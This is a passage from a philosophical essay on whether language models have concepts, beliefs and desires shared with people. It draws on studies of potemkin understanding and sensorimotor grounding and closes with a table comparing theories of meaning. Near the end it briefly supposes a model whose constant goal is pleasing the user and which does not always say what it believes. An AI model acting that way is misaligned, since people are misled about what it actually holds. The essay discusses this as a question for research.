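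Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer both externalists and internalists. Some externalists say that a model's words refer because they come from a community that already uses them to refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Kripke, that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same thing. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Against Cappelen and Dever, they object that causation isn't enough for representation, since otherwise every effect would represent its cause. They also challenge the principle that a name refers to the dominant cause of the information associated with it. Many people are called Muhammad, and if a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, the principle implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it tells some other Muhammad his credit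 score.

These are good replies to a theory that relies only on causal history, but most theories of representation also require the system to *use* the information. The pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge meets this requirement, because changing the pattern changes the model's output. Context can help with Muhammad as it does with "bat", since the model can represent a bank customer differently from a boxer.

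Internalists say that a word's meaning depends on its role in thought. On their view, a model means *and* by "and" if it infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern, with high and low voltages in place of true and false statements. The pattern is only about conjunction if A and B already have meanings. The unlabelled distances between dogs, cats and birds raised the same difficulty. It doesn't affect anyone who thinks meaning depends on reference as well as role.

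They compare a chatbot's words to the trail of an ant that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand. People can read a meaning into the trail by pretending that somebody wrote it, and the same pretence is often useful with chatbots because it leads people to true beliefs. But even if a chatbot's words were meaningless, it could still have thoughts. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of someone who reads French aloud without knowing the language. It may be unclear whether her words mean anything, but she certainly has beliefs. The generalisation about the gate depends on whether the chatbot has a belief about the dog, whatever its words mean.

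### From representing to wanting

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world, and they find evidence for this on each of the main theories of representation. They are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because these also require stable tendencies to act. An agent gets its goals from a user's instructions, often starts each session with no memory of the last one, and can behave very differently when a question is reworded slightly. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

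The source of the chatbot's goals shouldn't matter much, since a courier's goals also come from the company. But instability is a problem, because the generalisation about the gate works only if the belief lasts from when the chatbot reads the note until it tells the courier what to do. If rewording the note from "beware of the dog" to "the dog bites" changed what the chatbot did, there would be little point in saying it believed a dangerous dog was there.

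Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is more optimistic. He wants researchers to build tools that keep a running log of an AI system's goals and judgements. A list of the concepts it is using wouldn't be enough, because a system that is thinking about killing and about humans might be planning to kill humans or planning not to. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he proposes *generalised* propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

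He considers the objection that psychological principles true of humans may be false of AI systems. He replies that we can at least expect AI systems to follow some version of the principle that whoever wants something does what they believe will bring it about, because following it is plausibly part of what wanting and believing are.

This is a good defence of the within-person principle, but it doesn't support any specific generalisation. The thermostat follows Chalmers's principle but has almost nothing else in common with a person who wants a warm room, who might also put on a jumper or complain about the heating bill. If the principle is part of what it is to have attitudes, every system with attitudes will obey it, but we would still have to test, case by case, whether a system that thinks about dogs will treat them as we would expect a person to.

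### Knowing the definition

Teachers rely on the generalisation that people who can define a concept correctly can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this generalisation in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that exams work because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in the definition and in every haiku she writes, so one or two questions will reveal it.

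In their formal account, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels each possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any *human* interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A system has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with *f*\* on a keystone but not everywhere. (The name comes from the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to Russia.) So exams written for people are guaranteed to work for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

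The experiment covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then looked at how often a model went wrong in using a concept that it had defined correctly:

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
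| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing something to make it an example, or to stop it being one | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues calculated the first rate by doubling the share of wrong answers, so that pure guessing would score 1. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

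The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and far more capable ones have since replaced them, so these rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define something understand it, but people aren't always consistent either, as Hampton's example of scientists defining "behaviour" showed. The contrast between models and people is therefore probably less sharp than the formal definition suggests, although few people who can explain a rhyme scheme would fail to produce a rhyme.

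Potemkin understanding doesn't show that the models lacked the concepts either. A social externalist can say that GPT-4o has the concept of rhyme despite its mistakes, as Burge said his patient had the concept of arthritis despite his. But the results do show that sharing a concept doesn't guarantee sharing the abilities that usually go with it. We couldn't conclude from the delivery chatbot's excellent definition of a dangerous dog that it would recognise one from a customer's description.

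### What comes to mind

In 2025, Xu and colleagues compared models' ratings of words with people's. The ratings agreed closely on matters that have little to do with the senses or movement, and less closely on sensory and motor ones. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), concluded that a system could learn a good deal about emotion from language alone, but that its knowledge of sensation and movement would be poor. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions later work in which training a model on some of the human ratings improved its other ratings. The training may have changed how the model understood the words, or only taught it how people fill in such questionnaires.

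Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including the more recent Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models rated how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to things such as colour, taste, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's, compared with an expected maximum of about 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better.

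In two other experiments, the researchers asked the models to list what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into types and compared how often each type came up for each word. The best correlations between models and people were only about 0.37 and 0.33, against 0.97 and 0.91 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. The models' answers included more word associations and fewer feelings than people's did, and were much more like one another than like people's.

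The figures of 0.97 and 0.91 compare averages, which hide individual differences. One of Barsalou's students would have correlated at only about 0.7 with the average of a large group, so part of the gap would remain if we replaced the model with a randomly chosen person. But individual differences wouldn't explain why models from different companies all depart from the human average in the same direction.

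Some generalisations about people therefore seem to carry over better than others. We can predict fairly well whether a recent model will judge that "adventure" has to do with emotion if we know how people judge it, but we can't assume that the model will mention excitement just because the word makes people think of it. Chlapanis and colleagues found features inside one family of models that corresponded to categories such as social life and sensation, and amplifying these features produced more answers of the matching kind. So the models contain the information, but they don't use it as people do unless something causes them to.

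### Which thing is the thinker?

"The chatbot" could refer to several different thinkers, although so far we have treated it as one. It could be the *weights*, which stay fixed after training and which a company may use in millions of conversations at once. It could be a single *conversation*, which has its own changing activations and holds information that no other conversation has. Or it could be the *character* that the model portrays. If a user asks it to play a boy who is terrified of dogs, the boy believes that every dog bites, while the same weights generate replies to other users that describe most dogs as harmless.

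Whether the chatbot defers to people depends partly on whether we identify it with a conversation or with its weights. When a user explains that a mark made with a marker pen isn't a tattoo, the conversation changes but the weights don't. The chatbot may make the same mistake in the next conversation, unless its developers have retrained it or given it a memory. If the chatbot has the concept TATTOO because it defers to people, the conversation is a better candidate for having the concept than the weights are, though the weights may have acquired it through deference during training.

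Whether a model counts as unstable also depends on what we take the thinker to be. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session might produce a separate agent, in which case a model that plays chess with one user and writes poetry for another is no more inconsistent than two people with different hobbies. Alternatively, there may be one agent with a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, that doesn't always say what it believes. To decide between these, we would need to know whether the model's beliefs stay the same when its statements change. Methods for testing this are still unreliable. Millière and Buckner describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true, but did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

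There is a principled way to choose the thinker to which the generalisation about the gate applies. A belief and a desire explain an action only if they belong to the same thinker, so we should look for the smallest unit in which they combine to produce the action. Here that unit is a single conversation, in which the delivery chatbot reads the note, has the goal of protecting the courier and gives its instruction. The weights contain general information about dogs but none about this garden. If the company had asked the chatbot to speak as a cheerful cartoon postman, its tone might be different, but we wouldn't need the postman's beliefs to predict that it would say to keep the gate shut.

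Two conversations with copies of a chatbot that start from the same weights and instructions begin with exactly the same information, which never happens with two people. Even a strict holist must say that the copies have the same concepts, at least as far as conceptual role is concerned. On this view, millions of chatbots could fall under one psychological generalisation about dogs, although no two people do. The chatbots would stop sharing the concept as soon as their users told them different things.

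The table below applies each theory to the delivery chatbot in the conversation where it read the note. Every row except the last assumes that the chatbot has some kind of beliefs and goals.

| Theory | Does the chatbot share DOG with people? | Which generalisations would this license? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict holism | No, only with exact copies of itself | Only those that mention no particular content |
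| Moderate holism, or a small core of beliefs | Yes, if it accepts enough of the central beliefs about dogs | Those that depend on the central beliefs, such as that dogs can bite |
| Similarity | To some degree, and more in its judgements than in what comes to mind | Those about the respects in which tests find a close match |
| Fodor's atomism | Yes, if one of its states tracks dogs through what people write | The one about the gate, but none about fear or the smell of wet dogs |
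| Social externalism | Yes, if it accepts correction about what counts as a dog | The same as for atomism |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes, if dogs are the main source of its information about "dog" | The same as for atomism |
| Butlin's argument from function | Yes, if its training or design gives it a job that involves dogs | Those that concern the job |
| Two-factor theories | It shares the reference but not the whole role | Those for which reference is enough |
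| Communicative links | Yes, through the word "dog" | None by themselves, though they help to explain where its beliefs came from |
| Interpretationism | Yes, if beliefs about dogs make the best sense of what it does | Those that go on predicting its behaviour when someone rewords the note |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No, although people can usefully pretend that it does | None that are literally true of it |
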